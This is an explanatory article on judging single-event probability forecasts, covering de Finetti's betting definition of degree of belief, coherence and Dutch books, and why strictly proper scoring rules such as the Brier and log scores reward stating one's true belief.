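# Proper scoring rules and de Finetti's degrees of belief: can a forecast be judged against its own stated probability?

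## What does a probability for a single event say, and why is it hard to judge?

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent and the day stays dry, was the forecast wrong, and if so, in what sense? To judge forecasts, statisticians have devised scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Under "strictly proper" rules, forecasters can minimise the penalty they expect only by stating what they really believe. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) built a theory of probability on such beliefs, in which there is no true chance of rain for the forecaster to get right or wrong.

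A dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain was wrong. The forecast also gave a dry day a 30 per cent chance, and things with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. Similarly, NC State University's *What Does Chance of Rain Actually Mean* explains that rain after a forecast of 10 per cent doesn't make the forecast wrong, since rain should fall on about 10 of every 100 such days. Yet people often call a forecast wrong because the less likely outcome happened. *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, an essay on the American presidential election of 2016, calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". In the last days before that election, most analysts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70 and a 95 per cent chance of winning, and when Donald Trump won, many people declared the forecasters wrong.

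But if a dry day doesn't refute a 70 per cent chance of rain, then nothing that happens tomorrow can, since a wet day doesn't refute it either. The same is true of 10 or 99 per cent. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, states the general rule that only forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent are ever strictly correct or incorrect.

### The event, the belief and the forecast

Agreeing on what the event is removes some of the difficulty. A drizzle that wets the pavement, for example, might or might not count as rain. The US National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point in the forecast area, normally within a period of 12 hours. Forecasters call anything less a trace and count it as no rain. Because the forecast is for a point, such as one house, two people at opposite ends of a county can hear the same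 70 per cent and see different results.

The number matters as much as the definition, because without a number, or a word tied to a numerical range, there is very little to judge a forecaster against. The statistician David Spiegelhalter writes in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that in 1961 American military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success, but the report for President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance". He adds that British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent.

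For a given event, we need to distinguish three quantities. The outcome, x, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The degree of belief, p, is how strongly a person expects the event, as a number from 0 to 1. The forecast, q, is the probability the person states. q can differ from p, although people usually assume that forecasters say what they think. For example, a forecaster might believe that the probability of rain is 0.5 but announce 0.7, because the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a missed one. If the day is dry, everyone can see that q was 0.7 and x was 0, but only the forecaster knows that p was 0.5.

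### Expected value and variance

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, with each value weighted by its probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives an everyday case. Carrying an umbrella costs a person 1 unit of annoyance if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home costs 3 units if it rains and nothing if it is dry. With a 0.7 probability of rain, the expected costs are:

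- umbrella: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- no umbrella: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1

So the person should take the umbrella, as they should whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. If the day turns out dry, the person has lost 1 unit for nothing, but taking the umbrella was still the better choice the evening before. Nobody ever loses 0.3 units, because an expected value is an average and often cannot occur as an actual outcome.

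The outcome x likewise has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 therefore expects x to be 0.7 on average, while knowing that it will be 0 or 1. The expected value depends on whose probability we use. It is 0.5 for the forecaster who believes 0.5 but announces 0.7, and 0.7 for a listener who accepts the forecast.

Variance measures how far a quantity tends to stray from its expected value. To find it, take the distance of each possible value from the expected value, square it, and average the squares with the same weights as before. For x with a probability of 0.7:

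0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

In general, the variance of x is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a rough size for an ordinary miss. Here it is about 0.46, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. On the dry day the forecast missed by 0.7, or about one and a half standard deviations, which is statistically unremarkable.

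Forecasts for many days are easier to judge together than a forecast for one day. When events are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, their expected values and variances both add up. A hundred independent days at 0.7 have an expected total of 70 wet days, with a variance of 21 and a standard deviation of about 4.6, so 66 or 75 wet days would not be surprising. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) give an extreme example in *Calibration of probabilities*. If a person gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that does not by itself invalidate the assessment. But if a person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong. The expected number is 7,000 and the standard deviation is about 46, so 25 is about 152 standard deviations too low.

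Independence matters a lot there, because ten thousand households under the same storm provide evidence much closer to that of one outcome than of ten thousand. Even a long record can also contain few examples of a rare event. In *Radar Maxima* the researchers trained their system on data from December 2010 to December 2023 and tested it on the forecasts for 2024. They pooled the whole year, but the evidence still weakened for heavier rain because there was so little of it.

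### What the number could be a number of

A forecaster who predicts a temperature of 20 degrees can check it with a thermometer the next day. There is no "probability-ometer", as Spiegelhalter puts it in Scientific American, to check the 70 per cent. Whether we just lack the instrument or there is nothing to measure depends on what a probability is, and philosophers have not agreed on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the main interpretations.

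On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class in which the event happens. A 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on 70 per cent of days like tomorrow. But tomorrow alone has a frequency of either 0 or 1, and somebody has to decide which other days are like it. Richard von Mises, one of the best-known frequentists, held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

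On the physical reading, a probability is a chance, or propensity, meaning the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, whatever anyone thinks about it. A die has a tendency to land on a six, and perhaps tonight's atmosphere has a tendency to produce rain. A single day can then have its own probability, but critics object that nobody can test a claim about such a tendency when the set-up occurs only once.

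On the third reading a probability is a degree of belief. De Finetti defined it as one person's confidence that an event will occur, at one moment and with the information that person then has, in a passage that Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, quotes. It follows that two forecasters can have different probabilities for the same rain without either having misread an instrument. De Finetti did require that each person's probabilities fit together, a condition he called coherence. (Some philosophers add an evidential reading, on which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, whoever is or isn't convinced by it.)

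Spiegelhalter flips a coin, looks at it, covers it up and asks people for their probability of heads. Most hesitate and then still say "50–50", although the coin has landed and nothing random is left. Their answer makes sense as a statement of belief, but it is hard to defend as a statement of the physical chance that this coin now shows heads.

Rain forecasts are relatively easy to judge, because there are many days and many rain gauges. Dawid compares a 30 per cent rain forecast with two harder cases: the 87 per cent risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie, and Barack Obama's description of the raid on Osama bin Laden as a "55/45 situation". *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* explains why such numbers make people uneasy. If someone says that 40 per cent of the balls in an urn are white, a doubter can pull out a hundred balls and count. There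 is no similar way to check a 45 per cent chance of people landing on Mars before 2050, so the number looks invented. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reply, in effect, that a probability can still express what a person believes on the available evidence when no class of similar cases exists, as with the question of whether war will break out with North Korea. Their reply doesn't yet explain how to tell a good probability from a bad one.

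### Four things to judge

People who complain about the 70 per cent may have quite different faults in mind.

People may suspect that a forecaster doesn't believe the probability he states. A forecast is honest if the stated probability matches the forecaster's belief, whatever the weather does. A forecaster who believes 0.5 and says 0.7 gets the same dry day as one who believes 0.7. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, calls this match "consistency". Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that consistency is entirely in the forecaster's control. Yet other people can hardly check it. Brooks and Doswell had 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency, because they had no access to what the forecasters had thought. An outsider can use a proper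 scoring rule to try to arrange the rewards so that forecasters don't benefit from misreporting.

Or the complaint may be that the forecaster's numbers don't fit together. Someone who gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.4 has made a mistake, since exactly one of the two will happen and the probabilities should add up to 1. A critic can check this with arithmetic before knowing whether it rains. The check needs more than one probability, so a lone 0.7 passes automatically. A sincere forecaster can still fail it, because people can honestly hold beliefs that don't add up.

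The most common complaint about a forecast is that the number didn't fit what happened. Checking this means comparing q with x, which falls under what Murphy calls "quality". Because the two ordinarily differ by a lot on a single day, the comparison usually needs many outcomes. With a long record, one can check calibration, that is, whether rain fell on about 70 per cent of the days that got a 70 per cent forecast.

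Finally, someone may object to how the forecaster arrived at the number. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of what to look at and a way of turning that into a number. For rain, that means measuring temperature, air pressure and so on, and entering the measurements into a computer model. In Jolie's case, the doctors presumably looked up how often women with the same genetic mutation develop the disease, and doctors who sorted their patients differently could have reached a different figure. A meteorologist with a good model and a man who draws a slip marked "70" out of a hat can state the same q for the same day. Knowing that the day was dry doesn't help us tell the two apart. For that, we have to look at what each of them used, how the same procedure did on other days, and whether tomorrow is enough like those days for that record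 to apply.

Lichtenstein and colleagues report an older division, made by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968, that groups honesty and coherence as "normative" goodness and separates them from "substantive" goodness, the knowledge of the subject that goes into the assessment. Murphy's later list also includes value, the benefit people get from acting on a forecast. Value depends on the user as much as on the forecaster. Höltgen's umbrella carrier, who has a threshold of 0.25, acts the same way whether the forecast is 0.7 or 0.9, and so gets the same benefit from either.

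Honesty, coherence, fit and method need different tests because a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another. For example, two meteorologists might use the same good model and both believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain. One says 0.7, but the other wants to stand out and says 0.2. If the day stays dry, the second forecast is much closer to the outcome, even though the meteorologist who gave it did not believe it.

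## How did de Finetti define a degree of belief, and what did he require of it?

Nobody can see a degree of belief, so a theory built on such beliefs needs a way to put numbers on them. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took up this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". As Gillies (2000) recounts in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey thought it conceivable that an instrument could measure belief directly, but no such instrument exists. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't work well either, because they often feel nothing about their strongest beliefs, such as that the bread they are slicing will nourish rather than poison them. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and that bets are a good way to measure this.

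De Finetti had the same idea independently of Ramsey. He said that he had written a complete exposition by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Ramsey died that year, and his "Truth and Probability" came out in 1931. De Finetti seems not to have read it until after 1937. Galavotti writes in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti* that only the French mathematician Émile Borel, in 1924, had anticipated Ramsey's definition. In *Bayesianism* (1974), de Finetti also credited Augustus De Morgan, who had called probability a degree of belief in 1847.

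In 1931, de Finetti set out his philosophy in an essay without formulas, translated into English as *Probabilism* (1989), and the mathematics in a separate paper. He lectured on the subject in Paris in 1935, and the lectures were published in 1937 under a title that translates as "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources". The title fairly summarizes his theory, in which people supply their own probabilities within logical limits on how those probabilities can fit together. His large late work, *Theory of Probability*, appeared in 1970 and in English in 1974.

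### The price of a ticket

De Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event E as the price p, in pounds, at which that person would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays £1 if E happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 would trade at £0.70. If he buys, he gains £0.30 if it rains and loses £0.70 if it stays dry, so his expected gain is 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0. If he sells, the gains and losses are reversed, and his expected gain is still zero. In general, someone who buys S tickets gains S(x − p) pounds, where x is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative S means selling.

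It is important that the same price applies whether the person is buying or selling. Gillies imagines a psychologist, Ms A, who wants to measure the beliefs of Mr B. Ms A decides how many tickets to trade, and whether Mr B is buying or selling them, only after he has named a price. If Mr B knew he would be buying, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who quotes a price for BP shares without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

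Real dealers protect themselves by quoting two prices, and a real Mr B might do the same, buying at 0.6 and selling at 0.8 with no view about prices in between. De Finetti accepted that an exact degree of belief is a fiction. He thought it was useful because calculations need exact numbers, and harmless if people remember that the results are approximate. He also tried the method with his students, who named prices for the results of Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

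### Prices that lose whatever happens

Suppose Mr B quotes 0.8 for E and 0.4 for not-E. Ms A sells him one ticket on each, and he pays her £1.20. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so he gets £1 back and loses 20p whether or not E happens. If he had quoted 0.5 and 0.3, Ms A would have bought both tickets from him for 80p, and he would have had to pay out £1. He avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book". Prices are coherent if no opponent can make a Dutch book against them.

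The same reasoning gives the other rules of probability. A price above 1 is incoherent, because the ticket can never pay back what it cost, and a price below 0 means paying someone to take a ticket that can't lose them money. A ticket on something certain must cost exactly 1.

For the addition rule, take two events that cannot both happen, such as a home win and a draw in a football match. Mr B quotes 0.5 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.7 for "home win or draw". Ms A sells him the two separate tickets for 80p and buys the combined ticket from him for 70p. If the home side wins or draws, one of his tickets pays £1, but he owes Ms A £1 on the combined ticket. If the home side loses, no ticket pays. Either way he is 10p down. If he had quoted 0.9 for the combined ticket, Ms A would have made all the trades in the opposite direction and again gained 10p. So for exclusive events E and F,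 coherence requires

p(E or F) = p(E) + p(F).

The product rule needs a bet that is called off if a condition isn't met. Let F be the event that the home side's best striker plays, and let E be a home win. Mr B's conditional price, p(E given F), is the price at which he would buy or sell a ticket on a home win that is refunded if the striker doesn't play. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. Suppose Mr B quotes 0.5 for the striker playing, 0.6 for a win given that the striker plays, and 0.4 for the striker playing and the home side winning. Ms A then has him buy one ticket on "plays and wins" for 40p, sell one conditional ticket for 60p, and sell six tenths of a ticket on the striker playing for 30p. His gains, in pounds, are as follows.

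| What happens | Ticket on both, bought | Conditional ticket, sold | 0.6 of a ticket on the striker, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker plays, home win | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Striker plays, no home win | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Striker doesn't play | −0.40 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

To see why this happens, write a for the price of both events, b for the conditional price and c for the price of F. With one ticket bought, one conditional ticket sold and b tickets on F sold, the total in every row is bc − a. Mr B loses for certain if a is greater than bc, and Ms A can reverse the trades if a is smaller. So a must equal bc, or

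p(E and F) = p(E given F) × p(F).

De Finetti held that this equation needed a proof, because the price of a conditional ticket has a meaning independent of the equation. Many textbooks instead follow the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and treat the equation as the definition of conditional probability.

So anyone who breaks the rules is open to a sure loss. This would be a weak argument for the rules if people who kept them could suffer one too, but they can't. Suppose that Mr B's prices for a home win, a draw and an away win are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that Ms A trades any combination of tickets with him at those prices. By his own probabilities each trade has an expected value of zero, and expected values add up, so her whole set of trades has an expected value of zero as well. If her gains in the three cases are G₁, G₂ and G₃, then

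0.5G₁ + 0.3G₂ + 0.2G₃ = 0.

The three gains can't all be positive. If Ms A is to win 20p on a home win and 10p on a draw, she must lose 65p on an away win. The same averaging works for conditional bets. Together, the two halves show that a set of prices is coherent if and only if it obeys the rules of probability, which Gillies calls the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem.

De Finetti's addition rule covers any finite number of events. Kolmogorov extended it to infinite sequences of exclusive events, and most mathematicians have followed him, but de Finetti refused. People only bet on finitely many things, and he saw no justification for the extension beyond mathematical convenience. The extension also rules out believing that every positive whole number is equally likely to be picked, which he thought a person should be free to believe. If each number has the same positive probability, the total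 is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the extended rule gives a total of 0 instead of 1.

Financial theorists later used similar reasoning to ask which sets of prices allow no arbitrage, or riskless profit. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, argues that de Finetti's mathematical paper of 1931 already laid the foundations of arbitrage theory.

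### How little coherence demands

Coherence only concerns how one person's prices fit together. Mr B is coherent if he prices rain tomorrow at 0.01 and a dry day at 0.99, and so is Ms C if she prices rain at 0.99 and a dry day at 0.01. A trader could buy a ticket from Mr B for 1p that pays £1 if it rains, sell one to Ms C for 99p, and make 98p whatever the weather. But neither Mr B nor Ms C has made a sure loss. If it rains, Mr B loses 99p and Ms C gains 1p, and if it stays dry, Mr B gains 1p and Ms C loses 99p.

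De Finetti knew this could look odd. In *Probabilism* he describes a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw, and 39 a probability of 8/10. Given those probabilities, coherence requires only that the numerologist give at least 7/10 to both numbers coming up, because the probability that at least one doesn't is at most 1/10 + 2/10. De Finetti agreed that people would call the numerologist crazy, and he shared the feeling. But he compared it to his horror at someone who thinks castor oil is the most delicious drink in the world. He could shudder at such a person's taste, but he didn't see what it would mean to say the person was wrong.

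In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), de Finetti also rejected the idea that someone with no information should give every possibility the same probability. Believing that all the possibilities are equally likely is a definite opinion, which is different from having no opinion, just as believing that the temperature is zero degrees is different from not knowing it.

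### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti asked for so little because he thought there was nothing outside people's minds for their probabilities to match. In the preface to the 1974 English edition of *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capital letters, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The passage, which *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints with comments, compares belief in objective probability to belief in fairies, witches and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He already held this view in 1931, when he wrote that, whatever probability a person gives to an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

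In *Probabilism*, de Finetti gives his reasons as replies to people who think they can find an objective probability somewhere. Some look for it in symmetry. In an Italian lottery with 90 numbered balls, each ball seems to have the same chance because the balls are all alike. De Finetti answers that they have different numbers on them and lie in different places in the urn. His opponents will say that these differences have no influence on the draw, but for de Finetti, saying that something has an influence means only that learning about it would change one's probability. For example, a superstitious person who thinks that eclipses cause wars expects a war after seeing an eclipse, and de Finetti doesn't. So anyone who calls the 90 cases equal has already made a judgement of probability.

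Others try to define probability by frequency. The law of large numbers shows that, over a long series of trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. People misread this as a guarantee. Because the theorem already uses the idea of probability, it can't explain what a probability is to someone who doesn't know. Somebody also has to decide which events to count together, and de Finetti thought that people choose whichever class is useful to them.

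These replies work well against anyone who defines probability by symmetry or frequency, but less well against someone who takes physical chance as a basic feature of the world and doesn't try to define it in other terms.

In *Bayesianism*, de Finetti says that a person must take reasonable account of the objective data, including symmetries and frequencies. He denied that the data fix a single correct number, but his slogan is easy to misread as a claim that evidence doesn't matter. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, warns against another mistake, confusing de Finetti's view with that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who also tied probability to knowledge but considered it objective in that sense.

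Many readers have still concluded that de Finetti's theory accepts any coherent degrees of belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls it a permissive view that allows beliefs "we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that critics have mistaken one requirement, coherence, for the whole theory. On his reading, de Finetti was an instrumentalist, who saw probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, similarly describes him as a lifelong pragmatist. Coherent probabilities can be very good or very bad tools, so people have to work to find good ones. De Finetti told them to think about every aspect of a problem, compare it with other situations and look for the reasons behind other people's opinions. He warned them both against picking a number carelessly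 because it is "only subjective" and against leaving the choice to a mechanical procedure.

This is a good reply to the charge that de Finetti didn't care which probabilities people had. It doesn't give him a way to convict the numerologist, who may have thought long and hard about the number 7. As Berkovitz himself reports, de Finetti held that coherence was the only universal requirement on a probability. Beyond that he relied on good judgement and on shared experience, which under mild conditions brings different people's probabilities closer together. (He explained how people learn from frequencies with a condition called exchangeability.)

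### Objections to the bets

The theorem is about prices, so it applies to beliefs only if a person's prices reveal their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists this link among the argument's assumptions, and most objections concern it.

Some beliefs can't be tested by a real bet. If someone offers a ticket on whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, nobody will ever find out whether it should pay, so Mr B could quote 0.8 for the sneeze and 0.4 for no sneeze without losing any money. De Finetti therefore restricted probability to events that people can verify. Berkovitz thinks that this follows from his instrumentalism, because an expectation is no use as a tool if nothing could ever show it to be right or wrong. De Finetti deliberately left the meaning of "verifiable" loose, and allowed for degrees. One drawback is that scientists do seem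 to believe some universal laws more strongly than others, but Gillies, who otherwise defends the betting method, thinks that it can't measure belief in such a law.

One might also ask why a sure loss should worry someone who never bets. Ramsey's answer was that everyone bets all the time; a person who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. But people rarely face an opponent who can pick any combination of bets, and even if they did, losing money looks like a practical problem rather than a fault in what they believe. A common answer is that the loss is only a symptom of putting two values on the same thing. A ticket on not-E is worth £1 minus the value of a ticket on E, so when Mr B prices not-E at 0.4, he is in effect pricing E at 0.6, while also pricing it at 0.8. That is a mistake whether or not Ms A exploits it. Berkovitz prefers to answer that if probabilities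 are tools for dealing with uncertainty, a practical defect in them is a defect in the beliefs, and that critics who sharply separate the two are assuming that instrumentalism is false. De Finetti also had an argument for coherence that uses penalties instead of bets.

Hájek has pointed out that any set of prices that allows a sure loss also allows a sure gain, since the bets can be reversed. If Mr B quotes 0.8 for E and 0.4 for not-E, Ms A can make him lose 20p by selling him both tickets for £1.20. But she could also buy both from him at that price, and then he would gain 20p for certain. If the sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to be incoherent.

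Hájek's own solution is that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Someone with coherent prices of 0.7 and 0.3 will buy the two tickets if a seller offers them at 0.6 and 0.2, and will make a sure gain of 20p. So coherent people can make sure gains too. But only an incoherent person can be certain to lose by accepting bets that each look fair or better to them, and this restores the asymmetry that the argument needs.

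Another problem is that money isn't the same as what people value. Suppose that Mr B has savings of £500 and Ms A offers him a ticket that pays £500 if it rains. He may believe in rain to degree 0.7 and still refuse to pay £350, because losing most of his savings would hurt him more than winning another £150 would please him. His price would then understate his belief. Small stakes reduce this effect, but Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered to think carefully about trifles. He wanted to measure the stakes in utility, the value that a person puts on an outcome. Gillies thinks this creates a worse problem, because nobody has a satisfactory way to compare the value of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. He would rather find a sum small enough not to hurt Mr B and large enough to make him think. De Finetti started with money, but conceded in a 1964 footnote that using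 utility, as Ramsey did, could be better.

De Finetti eventually turned against bets because they involve an opponent. Mr B is supposed to name his true price because he doesn't know whether Ms A will buy or sell, but he can often guess. Suppose he believes in rain to degree 0.7 and thinks Ms A believes in it to degree 0.9. She will presumably buy at any price below 90p, so he does best to quote 89p for a ticket he thinks is worth 70p.

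A better-informed opponent distorts the price even more. Suppose that Ms A already knows whether it will rain. If it will, she buys from Mr B at his price r, and he loses 1 − r. If it won't, she sells to him, and he loses r. With a belief of 0.7, his expected loss is

0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r.

An honest quote of 0.7 gives him an expected loss of 42p, but a quote of 1 reduces it to 30p. So if he can't get out of the bet, he should say rain is certain, although he doesn't believe it.

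In 1981, in one of his last papers, de Finetti wrote that betting "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games", which is the study of how people should act when the result depends on what others do. By then he had long had an alternative, which *Theory of Probability* gives alongside the bets. Mr B states a number q and later pays a penalty proportional to (x − q)², the squared distance between q and the outcome x. His degree of belief is the number he would choose under this arrangement. Because no Ms A chooses a side, he gains nothing by guessing what she thinks or knows.

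Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought this second definition described something different from the first, as it would if a degree of belief were simply a betting price. De Finetti called his definitions "operational", and explained that he meant they allow people to measure the thing defined. On this reading, Mr B has his belief before anyone offers him a bet, and bets and penalties are two ways to measure it. De Finetti came to think penalties were the more reliable of the two.

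## Why does a proper scoring rule reward saying what one believes, and does it matter which rule is used?

De Finetti's penalty was the square of the distance between the forecast q and the outcome x. Squaring the distance changes what a forecaster should say, even though the plain distance |x − q| also shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster believes in rain to degree 0.7 and her penalty is |x − q|. She loses 1 − q if it rains and q if it stays dry. Mr B faced the same losses when he quoted prices to an opponent who already knew whether it would rain, and like him, she does best to say that rain is certain. For any belief p, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so unless p is exactly 0.5, the penalty is lowest at one end. A forecaster should therefore say 1 if she thinks rain more likely than not, and 0 if she thinks it less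 likely.

People still propose rules like this. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a version for quantities such as temperature, which rewards forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the value that occurred. This encourages them to exaggerate the probability of whatever they think most likely.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists call the squared penalty the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

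To check that the squared penalty works, take a forecaster with belief p. She pays (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so she expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

If we add and subtract p², this becomes

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part is the variance of x, which she can't change by choosing a different q. The second part is the squared distance between what she says and what she believes. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best to say exactly what she believes.

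| Forecast q | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Squaring the distance works because each further step towards certainty of rain lowers the penalty by less if it rains and raises it by more if it doesn't. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the penalty by 0.07 if it rains and raises it by 0.13 if it doesn't. For someone who believes 0.7, the expected reduction is 0.049 and the expected increase is 0.039, so the step is worth taking. The next step, from 0.7 to 0.8, lowers the penalty by only 0.05 and raises it by 0.15. The expected reduction is then 0.035 and the expected increase 0.045, so she should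 stop at 0.7. Under the plain distance, every step lowers or raises the penalty by 0.1, so if the first step is worth taking, all the others are too.

Dawid uses these penalties, multiplied by 100, in a quiz. One question is whether crystals of common salt are octahedral or cubical. Players pick an answer, attach a probability between 0.5 and 1, and look up their penalty in a table. Someone who wrongly picks "octahedral" with probability 0.65 loses 42.2 points. Dawid also shows the table without its probability column. Players can still choose a row, because each row lists one penalty for being right and one for being wrong, and the row they prefer reveals their degree of belief. De Finetti needed this because a definition of probability shouldn't rely on people already knowing what a probability is.

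Brier tried his score on ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. On the scale used here, which halves his scores, the forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who always said 0.3 would have scored 0.21, and someone who always said 0.2 would have scored 0.22. Brier thought that a forecaster would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

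Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy seem to have coined the word "proper" for rules like this in 1968. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Suppose a rule gives a penalty of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely doesn't happen, and 0 otherwise. If she believes in rain to degree 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.3 whether she says 0.51, 0.7 or 1. This rule is proper, because she can't lower her expected penalty by misstating her belief. But it isn't strictly proper, because it gives her a reason to be honest only about which side of one half her belief is on.

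All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected penalty. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call such a person risk-neutral, but people often aren't. They also note that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if one multiplies it by a positive number or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. So an employer who would rather pay forecasters than fine them can offer £100 minus £100 times the Brier score.

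### The log score

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a different penalty, the log score, in his 1952 paper "Rational Decisions". The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it stays dry. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a forecast of 0.7 is 0.36 on a wet day and 1.20 on a dry one.

A forecaster with belief p expects to pay

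−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

If she is honest, q = p and this becomes

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is called the entropy of her belief. Like the variance, it is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. If she says something else, she pays the entropy plus an extra amount:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This extra amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. To show that it is never negative, we can use the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, and equal to it only when t = 1. Applying this to q/p and to (1 − q)/(1 − p), we get

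p log(q/p) + (1 − p) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0.

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least 0 and equals 0 only when q = p. The log score is therefore also strictly proper.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, the best forecast is the probability one believes, but the two rules penalize departures from it differently. For someone who believes 0.7, saying either 0.5 or 0.9 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, saying 0.5 adds 0.08 and saying 0.9 adds 0.15, so the penalty for exaggerating is nearly twice the penalty for understating by the same amount.

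### A recipe for every proper rule

Under both rules, someone who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of H(p) if they report p, and H(p) plus an extra amount if they report anything else. For the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p), and for the log score it is the entropy. Both functions are concave, meaning their graphs are arched so that a straight line between any two points on the graph lies below it.

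We can also go the other way, and start from any smooth, strictly concave curve H. The rule

S(x, q) = H(q) + (x − q)H′(q),

where H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q, is then strictly proper.

This follows from the shape of the arch, drawn above the numbers from 0 to 1. The tangent at the stated probability q is the straight line that just touches the arch there. Its height above 0 is the penalty if the event doesn't happen, and its height above 1 is the penalty if it does. Because the line is straight, its height above any p in between is the average of the two penalties, weighted by 1 − p and p, which is the penalty a person with belief p expects. Every tangent lies on or above the arch, so her expected penalty can't be lower than H(p). It equals H(p) only if she states p, because no other tangent touches the arch at that point. Otherwise it exceeds H(p) by the gap between the line and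 the arch at p.

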